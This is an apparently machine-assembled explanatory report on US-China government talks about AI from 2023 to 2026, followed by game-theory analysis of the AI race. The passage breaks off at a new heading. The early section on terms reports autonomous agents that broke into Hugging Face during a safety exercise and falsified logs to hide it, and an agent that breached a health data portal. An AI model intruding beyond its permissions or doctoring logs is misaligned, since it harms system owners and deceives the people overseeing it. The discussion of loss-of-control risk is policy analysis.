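# US-China cooperation on AI: why it is politically difficult, and whether scientists' shared concerns can bridge the governments

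## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and compete over it, but since 2023 their governments have also talked, on and off, about its dangers. By early December 2026 the talks had produced little that would count as a legal agreement. The two governments had announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel through which each could tell the other about AI incidents. Their presidents had also twice endorsed the principle that people should stay involved in certain military decisions, once in writing and once in a conversation that an American official described afterwards.

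It is harder to establish whether the dialogue and the channel are operating. On 3 December The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper relaying a South China Morning Post report, described the status of both as unclear. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping were by then days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

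### Terms, and the forms that cooperation can take

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build them, and Chinese developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot are trying to catch up. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Milder incidents have already occurred. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a safety exercise. The agents were built with OpenAI models and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

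An episode like that falls short of loss of control as long as people can still switch the agents off, but it can be dangerous between rivals. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what would happen if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The practical case for an incident channel rests more on this worry than on any shared theory of AI risk.

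Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outsiders, and Track 2 talks are between people who hold no office, such as scientists and former officials. This section covers only Track 1 and relies mostly on readouts, the summaries that each government writes of a meeting for its own purposes. When the same sentence appears in both readouts, officials have probably negotiated it. When a sentence appears in only one, the other side may not accept it, or may accept it but prefer not to say so publicly.

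Governments can cooperate on AI in several ways, and the ways differ greatly in what they ask of each side. From the least to the most demanding, they are roughly these:

- Talking. Officials meet and exchange views. This costs time and little else, and either side can stop whenever it likes.
- Warning each other of incidents. A government must first find out about accidents inside its own companies, and then admit them to a rival.
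- Sharing test methods, meaning the ways in which each side checks a model for dangerous abilities before its release. A state that explains its tests may give away something about what its models can do.
- Promising limits on use. Each side may build what it likes but undertakes not to use it in certain ways, for example to launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision.
- Limiting development itself, through a ceiling on how capable new systems may become or on how fast they improve. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed something like this for legislation: a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement.

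The order is only rough. A promise not to do something that neither side meant to do requires very little of either government, and an honest warning system could easily require more. Still, the list helps in asking what, if anything, a government would have to do differently because of each announcement.

### The Biden years: Woodside, Geneva, Lima

The official record begins in early November 2023, when both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. In it, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. On 15 November, President Joe Biden met Xi in Woodside, California, mainly to repair relations after a Chinese balloon had flown over American territory that year and the two militaries had gone through a long break in contacts.

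When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, they agreed to hold government talks on AI. The White House readout has a single sentence about AI, in which both leaders accept that advanced systems carry risks and that the talks should deal with them and make the technology safer. The Chinese readout also listed government talks on AI among the areas for dialogue and cooperation. Press reports before the meeting had raised hopes of a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but neither readout contained one.

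In 2024 the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in the United Nations General Assembly. On 21 March the Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development, which had more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in building AI capacity, which chiefly concerns help for developing countries.

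In 2024 the United States and China sponsored each other's UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, although they rarely sponsor each other's technology initiatives. This is evidence that the two governments could agree on general language about civilian AI. But the resolutions are not binding, leave out military uses, and are addressed to all UN members. They do not oblige Chinese or American officials to do anything for, or with, each other.

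The talks on AI that Biden and Xi had promised took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on the National Security Council staff, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. The choice of delegates may mean that the Americans saw the talks as being about technology, while the Chinese saw them as being about relations with the United States.

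The American readout described a candid and constructive exchange in which the US side raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese readout also called the talks constructive, but it recorded a stern protest against American restrictions on China's AI sector and a call for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. The two delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another round, and no second round took place before Biden left office. This was the only time before 2026 that the two governments met specifically to discuss AI, and they reached no agreement.

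Biden and Xi were more definite when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that they wanted to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner. Unlike the earlier shared statements, the one on nuclear weapons sets a rule about what machines may not do.

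The United States had already adopted human control over nuclear launch decisions as national policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. What was new in Lima was that China made it, in public and to the American president. That is a real diplomatic result, but there is no sign that either side had planned to let software decide on a nuclear launch. The statement also came without a definition of "human control", a procedure for checking compliance or a follow-up meeting. It still allows an AI system to assess incoming warnings or rank targets and pass its advice to a hurried human commander.

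Biden left office two months later, and the two governments agreed on almost nothing about AI in the following year. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing declaration and the United States, now under Trump, refused to. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, but the meeting was about trade and ended without an agreement on AI.

### Beijing and New York, 2026

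AI returned to the agenda when Trump made a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would hold a dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). This was in substance the same promise made at Woodside two and a half years earlier.

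Observers disagreed about the meeting's value from the beginning. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said it had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue between the two countries, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists convened the week after the visit by Stanford's DigiChina project, was less optimistic, and its introduction refers to the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels. Events that summer gave some support to each view. In July, Reuters reported that the two governments were planning an official AI dialogue before Xi's return visit. According to Asia Times (2026), the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property looked likely to top that summit's agenda.

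US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two teams at the preparatory talks in New York on Sunday 20 September, which were mainly about trade. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua published in China Daily, devotes its last sentence to AI, which states that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". The American side put more emphasis on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel during these meetings.

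Technology advisers had faced diplomats in Geneva, but in New York the two men negotiating tariffs also handled AI. They have far better access to their presidents than the Geneva delegations did, which helps in getting something announced. But AI safety also has to compete for their time with trade issues such as soybeans, and a trade dispute could easily interrupt the talks.

### The Washington summit and its two texts

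Xi's state visit to the United States ran from 23 to 25 September. On its last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet, and on 26 September the Chinese foreign ministry published a list of eight "deliverables and understandings". Both mentioned AI. The two documents overlap, but each government wrote its own for its own audience, and neither is a treaty or a joint statement.

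The White House published the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which the local news site Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese list as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Their passages on AI appear side by side below.

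| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
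| Incident channel | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | No entry |

The sentences match so closely that officials must have worked from a common draft. Only three differences of wording and one gap remain.

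In the American version the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese version the two sides have agreed to establish it. This difference matters little, because both versions refer to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one, most likely the New York talks of 20 September. The difference between "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one matters even less, though only the American wording would allow a meeting in October.

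The two governments have not agreed on what to call the technology. The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI, as its term for AI in general. Trump wrote on his social media platform that Xi "seemed to like" it. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that China neither confirmed nor denied this. The Chinese foreign ministry said in a separate statement that it "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". It did not adopt the term, however, and its own list uses "AI" throughout.

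The choice of label may be mostly vanity, but specialists generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, and nobody claims that the incident channel is only for those. An official deciding whether a rogue piece of software counted as an "SI incident" would get no help from the American label, and "AI incident" would be little better because neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz pointed out at the time that it was unclear which events would warrant using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the November talks, asked whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the channel.

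The Chinese list places AI seventh of eight items, between cooperation against narcotics and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. The list is followed by an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the incident channel, and the agreement does not mention AI, though a military accident involving an AI system would presumably be handled under it. According to The Korea Times, the Chinese side made the memorandum public. The relevant working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but progress towards a text has been slow because officials within the US administration disagree about it.

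CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but quoted analysts who thought new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. That seems about right for the AI items. The new element since Woodside was the incident channel, which the two governments agreed to create without agreeing on its purpose.

### Shenzhen, and what Bessent said afterwards

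On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, what he hoped to get from the next summit. According to his prepared remarks, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He also expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before their release. That would go further than both September texts, which refer only to exchanging views, but Bessent did not claim that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to it.

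Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of that year's APEC summit. The mood was friendly, with a brief hug at the foot of the aircraft stairs, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes fresh friction over American chip restrictions. A US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of computing power in overseas data centres took effect the same day, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

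The next day Bessent announced in a CNBC interview what he counted among the trip's major achievements. The case for a new agreement rests on his words, which the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports most fully. Bessent first said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

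These are three different commitments. The first covers every military decision that involves AI, even the choice of a route for a supply convoy. The second covers only major actions, so it would allow autonomous systems in small ones, such as a drone that picks its own target in a skirmish. The third covers only the launch of an operation, not what happens afterward. A television interview can't be expected to be as precise as a treaty, but if this interview is the only public statement of what the presidents agreed, nobody outside the room knows which of the three commitments they made.

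The Chinese account does not settle the question. Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff (2026), reported that Xi had urged Trump to join China in guarding against AI's security risks and ensuring that the technology "remains under human control". This wording does not mention armed forces. Xi had taken the same position eight weeks earlier, when he said in his opening remarks at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Financial Express, *US-China talks*). Xinhua's sentence is compatible with Bessent's account, since an army that launches operations without any human involvement has not kept AI under human control. But it is equally compatible with Xi repeating a general formula and Bessent hearing more in it than Xi meant to promise.

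VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the military understanding. After the Lima talks, by contrast, both governments published the same sentence. The Shenzhen understanding was broader than Lima's because it covered conventional as well as nuclear force, but human "involvement" is a weaker standard than human "control", since a person who presses a button when a machine prompts him is still involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without a clear definition of which decisions humans must make, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice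 or how anyone would monitor compliance.

None of this shows that Bessent was wrong. He was on the trip, he leads the American side of the relationship, and he would have had to face his Chinese counterparts again if he had invented his account. The presidents probably said something to each other about human involvement in military decisions, but what they said has not been established.

### Did the November exchange happen?

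Both September texts promised another round of the AI dialogue by the end of November, but there is no public confirmation that it took place. The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Bessent and He did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, the most likely place for one.

The promised session was probably delayed. Governments usually announce a successful first session of a new dialogue, and these two had good reason to, with another summit coming. Lower-ranking officials may still have met without announcing it. Trump also told Fox News that he had spoken with Xi about AI and that both leaders wanted regulations, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report published by Mint. An official could loosely count that conversation as the promised exchange.

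The incident channel, too, is best treated as an agreed intention until either government announces that it is operating. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the sides had agreed to establish. In early December Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, urged both governments at a forum in Hong Kong to put the mechanism into practice by aligning their definitions of AI accidents and deciding which incidents each must report. The governments would have to settle these points before they could use the channel.

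### How far down the list the agreements reach

The forms of cooperation set out earlier make it possible to compare three years of announcements.

| Agreement | Form of cooperation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Talking | One round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| Two UN resolutions, March and July 2024 | Talking; general principles for all states | No bilateral commitments |
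| Lima, November 2024 | Promise to limit use, for nuclear weapons decisions | No definition and no procedure for checking |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talking | AI discussions within the trade talks in New York |
| Washington, September 2026 | Talking, and warning of incidents | Status of both unclear in early December |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Promise to limit use, for major military operations, on Bessent's account | No written text |

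The table does not include sharing test methods, because so far Bessent has only said he expected it. It also leaves out limits on development, because no text since 2023 commits either government to cap a model's capabilities, slow a training run or hold back a release, or to discuss such limits.

There is little sign that this will change soon. Trump said at the time of the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Around the Shenzhen meeting, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. It is unclear how this fits with his remark to Fox News about regulations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, but calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable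 future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the Washington summit that its limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate.

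## Why does rivalry block agreement even when both sides fear the same accident?

Two rivals can fear the same accident equally, and each can still have good reasons to keep running the risk. Political scientists and game theorists use this to explain three years of thin results, and their explanation applies even to governments that fully believe in the dangers of AI. Disbelief in those dangers by one government or the other may also have contributed.

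### Security dilemmas and relative gains

States have no higher authority to protect them, so they look after themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for managing AI far more capable than people, stresses that states can end up competing for power without any wish to dominate anyone. This happens because one state's precautions look like threats to its rivals, who then take precautions of their own. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, notes that the dilemma is most severe when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

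AI makes agreement especially hard. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government mend its own networks or break into someone else's, and an outsider watching the data centre cannot tell which. Each side's strength is also hard to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead, and a cautious defence ministry will plan for the worse possibility.

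A separate problem is that states may care about relative gains, meaning whether they gain more from a bargain than their rival does. Suppose a joint safety rule would leave both countries richer and safer, but would also let China close part of the gap with the United States. A US government worried about the balance of power might refuse to sign, because China would be in a stronger position in the next dispute. Inspections can ease a security dilemma by showing that the rival is keeping its word, but they don't help when a government objects to the terms themselves.

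### The race as a game

Game theorists study situations like this with small tables of invented scores. Suppose the United States and China each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race towards the most powerful AI or hold back. The American score comes first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

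In a simple model of the rivalry, if China holds back, Washington earns 5 points by racing and 4 by holding back. If China races, Washington earns 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Washington therefore races whatever it expects China to do. Beijing reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both kept quiet than if both talked. Trust does not help, because Washington would earn more by racing even if it were certain that Beijing would keep a promise to hold back.

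To include the accident, we assume that a country racing alone loses control of its system with probability *q*. It scores −10 if that happens and 5 if it doesn't, so its average score is 5 − 15*q*. The other scores stay the same to keep the arithmetic simple.

Once *q* passes 1/15, or about 7%, racing alone is worth less than the 4 that each side gets when both hold back, so neither country wants to race if the other holds back. But if the other side races, racing yields 2 and holding back yields 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag but will settle for a rabbit if he suspects that the other will leave.

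A government's best choice now depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to the other holding back. Holding back yields 4*p* on average and racing yields *p*(5 − 15*q*) + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is greater than 2/(1 + 15*q*).

| Chance of losing control (*q*) | Value of racing alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | No level is enough |
| 5% | 4.25 | No level is enough |
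| 10% | 3.5 | 80% |
| 20% | 2 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 36% |

A 10% chance of losing control of a very powerful system would be an appalling risk in any other industry. But a government in this game does better to race if it is only 70% sure that its rival will hold back. Each government could accept the 10% figure, know that the other accepts it, and still race.

Simplifying the other scores makes little difference. An uncontrolled system would cause harm across borders, so a fuller version would apply the loss of 10 to both countries, whichever one built the system, and would also count the risk when both race. The confidence needed then falls only slightly, to 78% at a 10% risk and 44% at a 20% risk.

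The results change more if being left behind is a disaster in its own right, worth −5 instead of the 0 in the table. The confidence needed then rises to 93% at a 10% risk and 78% at a 20% risk. The 1/15 threshold does not change, so fear of losing the race does not rule out an agreement, but it makes each side demand far more reassurance before signing.

Agreement is even harder when governments care about relative gains. If a government counts only the gap between its own score and its rival's, a disaster that gives both countries a score of −10 leaves the gap at zero. Racing alone against a cautious rival is then worth 5(1 − *q*), which is better than the zero gap from joint restraint unless disaster is certain. No government cares only about the gap, but the more it cares about its lead, the less weight it gives to an accident that hurts everyone.

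The two governments may also disagree about the risk, *q*. If Beijing puts it at 10% and Washington puts it at 3%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and if Beijing knows this, it will race too. Cooperation therefore requires both governments to share the fear, and each to know that the other does.

Scientists can influence *q*, or at least what governments believe about it, by gathering evidence on how AI systems escape control and presenting it in both capitals. Verification, meaning ways for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement, affects *p*. At a 5% risk, neither side in this game would hold back, however thorough the inspections. At a 20% risk with 30% confidence, greater alarm might eventually persuade them to hold back, but inspection would be more direct.

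When scientists warn that future AI could be powerful enough to escape human control, they also advertise its power. Suppose their warnings raise the value of winning safely from 5 to 8. Racing alone is then worth 8 − 18*q*, and the threshold for any agreement rises from about 7% to 22%. Experts who want governments to slow down have to make the danger more vivid without making the prize look bigger, which is hard to do.

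### What the racing models add

Abraham and colleagues give a more general version of the threshold. In their model, two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks, choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The temptation to accelerate is the extra chance of finishing first multiplied by the advantage of first place over second. If accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and first place is worth 10 more than second, the temptation is worth 2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm from a dangerous AGI is smaller than that, but mutual caution can hold if the harm is larger.

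In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again and again until somebody builds AGI. Cooperation then becomes easier because each country can punish cheating in the next round, provided that cautious development brings decent benefits in the meantime. But if both sides come to think that AGI is about to arrive, the threat of punishment loses its force because there may be no next round, so in this model the two governments would do better to negotiate early. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, similarly finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

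How bad the accident would be matters as much as how likely it is. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, a philosophy teacher calculates that if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk turns the race into a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate if the other does. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. On these assumptions, people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma either think catastrophe is very unlikely or do not think extinction is much worse than defeat.

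In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the main assumption in the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished, and losing control of the system would be as dangerous as losing a war. Even keeping control could be almost as bad for a democracy, because a handful of people would hold overwhelming power at home. They conclude that governments that accept the assumption should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, which makes the race a stag hunt, or what they call a trust dilemma.

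They also show how a government that understands the danger might still race. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster, and that if it refrains there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which Washington considers just as bad. Washington will then build, knowingly accepting a 10% chance of ending human history. Katzke and Futerman answer that each state would refrain if it believed the other would. They illustrate this by scoring mutual restraint at 10 for each side, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and being left behind at 0. With those scores, a government needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will also refrain, compared with 80% in the example above. Nobody has measured either set of numbers, and much of the disagreement about whether a deal is possible is about what those numbers should be.

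*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents one of the earliest models of an AI race, found that knowing more about a rival is not always good. In the model, several teams of differing ability each decide how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down. The fastest team wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The model also includes a measure of enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

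Danger always rises with enmity and usually rises with the number of teams, as one would expect. The effect of information is odder. Take two teams with maximum enmity, and let ability vary over twice the range that precautions do. The formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows how able anyone is, itself included. The chance is 33% if each knows only its own ability, and 42% if both know everything. A leader that can see its rival close behind cuts its precautions until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete, and the closer the rival, the deeper the cut. Halving the enmity brings the 42% down to 23%. (Openness is not always worse than secrecy. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than ability, the race is safer if everyone's ability is public than if each team knows only its own.)

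This matters for any plan to swap information about advanced AI models. In the theoretical model, the harm comes from knowing how capable the other side is, while cooperation in a stag hunt requires knowing whether the other side is keeping its promise. An exchange of test methods, which Bessent hopes for, could easily give each side some of both kinds of knowledge.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is no worse than losing to the bitterest enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be much worse than that, and varies how far one state is ahead of the other. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The paper sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on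 surveys of AI researchers, and then calculates how bad a catastrophe must seem, compared with how good a safe victory would be, before a state prefers to pause.

Whether the two states would pause depends heavily on how far one leads the other. Suppose the winner takes everything and neither state has much doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the two are level, a mutual pause becomes possible in the model once catastrophe seems about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Each state would pause whatever the other did only once the ratio reached almost nine.

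A state with a lead big enough to win 88% of the time if both sides behave alike would pause whatever its rival did once the ratio of catastrophe's harm to victory's value passed roughly 1.4. It would probably win anyway and has more to lose from an accident. The laggard would keep racing, even against a leader that had paused, until the ratio reached about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these thresholds "Subversion". In that range, both sides consider catastrophe worse than victory is good, but the pause still fails because the laggard sees the leader's caution as a chance to win.

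### Would a decisive American lead be safer?

Some Americans conclude that the United States should stop looking for a bargain and win by a wide margin. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in 2024. He argued that a "healthy lead" would let American developers use some of that lead to work on safety at the critical moment, and that Washington could then offer the rest of the world a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues set out this argument and then criticise it. Also in 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that democracies should use AI to gain military superiority. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

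Formal models support the argument that a larger lead allows more caution, and they support it more than its critics usually admit. In the open-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's precautions rise in direct proportion to its lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader is more willing to pause the further ahead it is. Building a lead also does not require anyone to trust Beijing.

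Washington would have to give up some of its lead in AI to allow more work on safety, and there is little sign that it is willing to. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has declared its ambition to dominate AI while showing little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intended. Trump resisted new guardrails in September to protect the US lead, and a government with that priority will not readily give up part of the lead for more testing.

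The plan also assumes that China would let it happen. Katzke and Futerman argue that if China can steal the results of an American project, the lead will not last, and if it cannot, it has a stronger motive to attack the project before completion. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that such threats already hold the major powers in check. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, because any state that makes a bid for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres, by hacking or, in the extreme, by bombing. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In the game, the threat of sabotage reduces the payoff of 5 that tempts a country to race alone.

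If sabotage worked, it would stabilise the race without any trust. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would work, because it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI project and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over what looks like harmless research. They do not rule out war, however, if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. The weakness of both strategies is that governments would rely on them most when they had the least time and the poorest information.

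### Which game do the two governments think they are in?

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a United Nations scientific panel's report, summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The gap between the two countries' best models could be a good deal narrower, because a developer can make up for some of the shortage with more efficient methods or by training a model on the outputs of a better one, which US officials accuse Chinese companies of doing.

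Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks, VOA reports. Kyle Chan said in The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve talks. The two remarks are compatible if McGuire's describes the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model and Chan's describes the leader. A leader that feels safe is freer to discuss restraint. A laggard that still hopes to win has less reason to restrain itself and more reason to welcome restraint by the leader. But Chan was speaking only of dialogue, and a government that feels comfortably ahead may also decide that it doesn't need a deal.

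Trump talks as if the US and China were in a prisoner's dilemma with an enormous prize. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", he declared in September. His policy is less consistent. His administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues see as evidence that Washington has not settled into a race. The November curbs on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres suggest the opposite.

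The LessWrong post mentions another possibility in a footnote. If the risk seems very low and losing seems less bad than winning seems good, both sides may prefer an all-out race to a mutual pause. Game theorists call this deadlock, and it leaves nothing to negotiate, because neither side wants the other to stop badly enough to stop itself. Trump's objection to anything that would "stifle" the technology sounds more like deadlock than a prisoner's dilemma, since he does not seem to value mutual restraint as highly as a prisoner's dilemma assumes.

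China's position is harder to read. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of the AI race, as saying that the story of such a bid is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan in 2025 to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's ambitions need not be the state's, but an American official might reasonably not rely on that distinction. Xi's calls to keep AI under human control fit a government that is willing to hold back if the other side does, but they fit equally well with one that is behind and wants the leader to slow down.

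On this evidence, neither government behaves as if it were in a stag hunt over the development of AI. A player in a stag hunt who wanted mutual restraint would naturally start by offering to hold back if the other side did, and neither government has made that offer. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could itself push China into one. Game theory supports this concern, because in a stag hunt, a side that believes the other is racing does best to race too.

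### Where the models mislead

Private companies build America's frontier models, and they compete with one another at least as fiercely as with anyone in China. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and firms follow, but they acknowledge several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers. They cite Sergey Brin's demand that Google's AI staff work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI, and Google's closest competitors are American. A promise from Washington to Beijing would mean little unless Washington could impose it on these companies, which would require a kind of regulation that Trump rejects. Politicians also have interests of their own, and Roussel and colleagues concede that a party facing an election every four years may choose what is bad for the country in the long run.

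Most of the models also assume that AI could provide a decisive military advantage and that leaders know it. Katzke and Futerman point out that such an advantage would require AI to improve very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could prevent even a superintelligence from doing so. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss the subject as science fiction. Leaders who think this way are unlikely to start a war over a data centre, but they are also unlikely to make concessions to prevent a loss of control they do not believe in.

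Finally, the games offer only two choices, race or hold back, but real governments have many more, and they can race while still telling each other when something has gone wrong. Warning a rival about a runaway program embarrasses a government and may reveal a few secrets, but it need not slow any laboratory down, so the temptation to cheat is much smaller than in the table. The September agreement on an incident channel is this kind of cooperation, and the two governments could reach it without settling which game they are playing.

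## Why is cooperation with China hard to defend in Washington?

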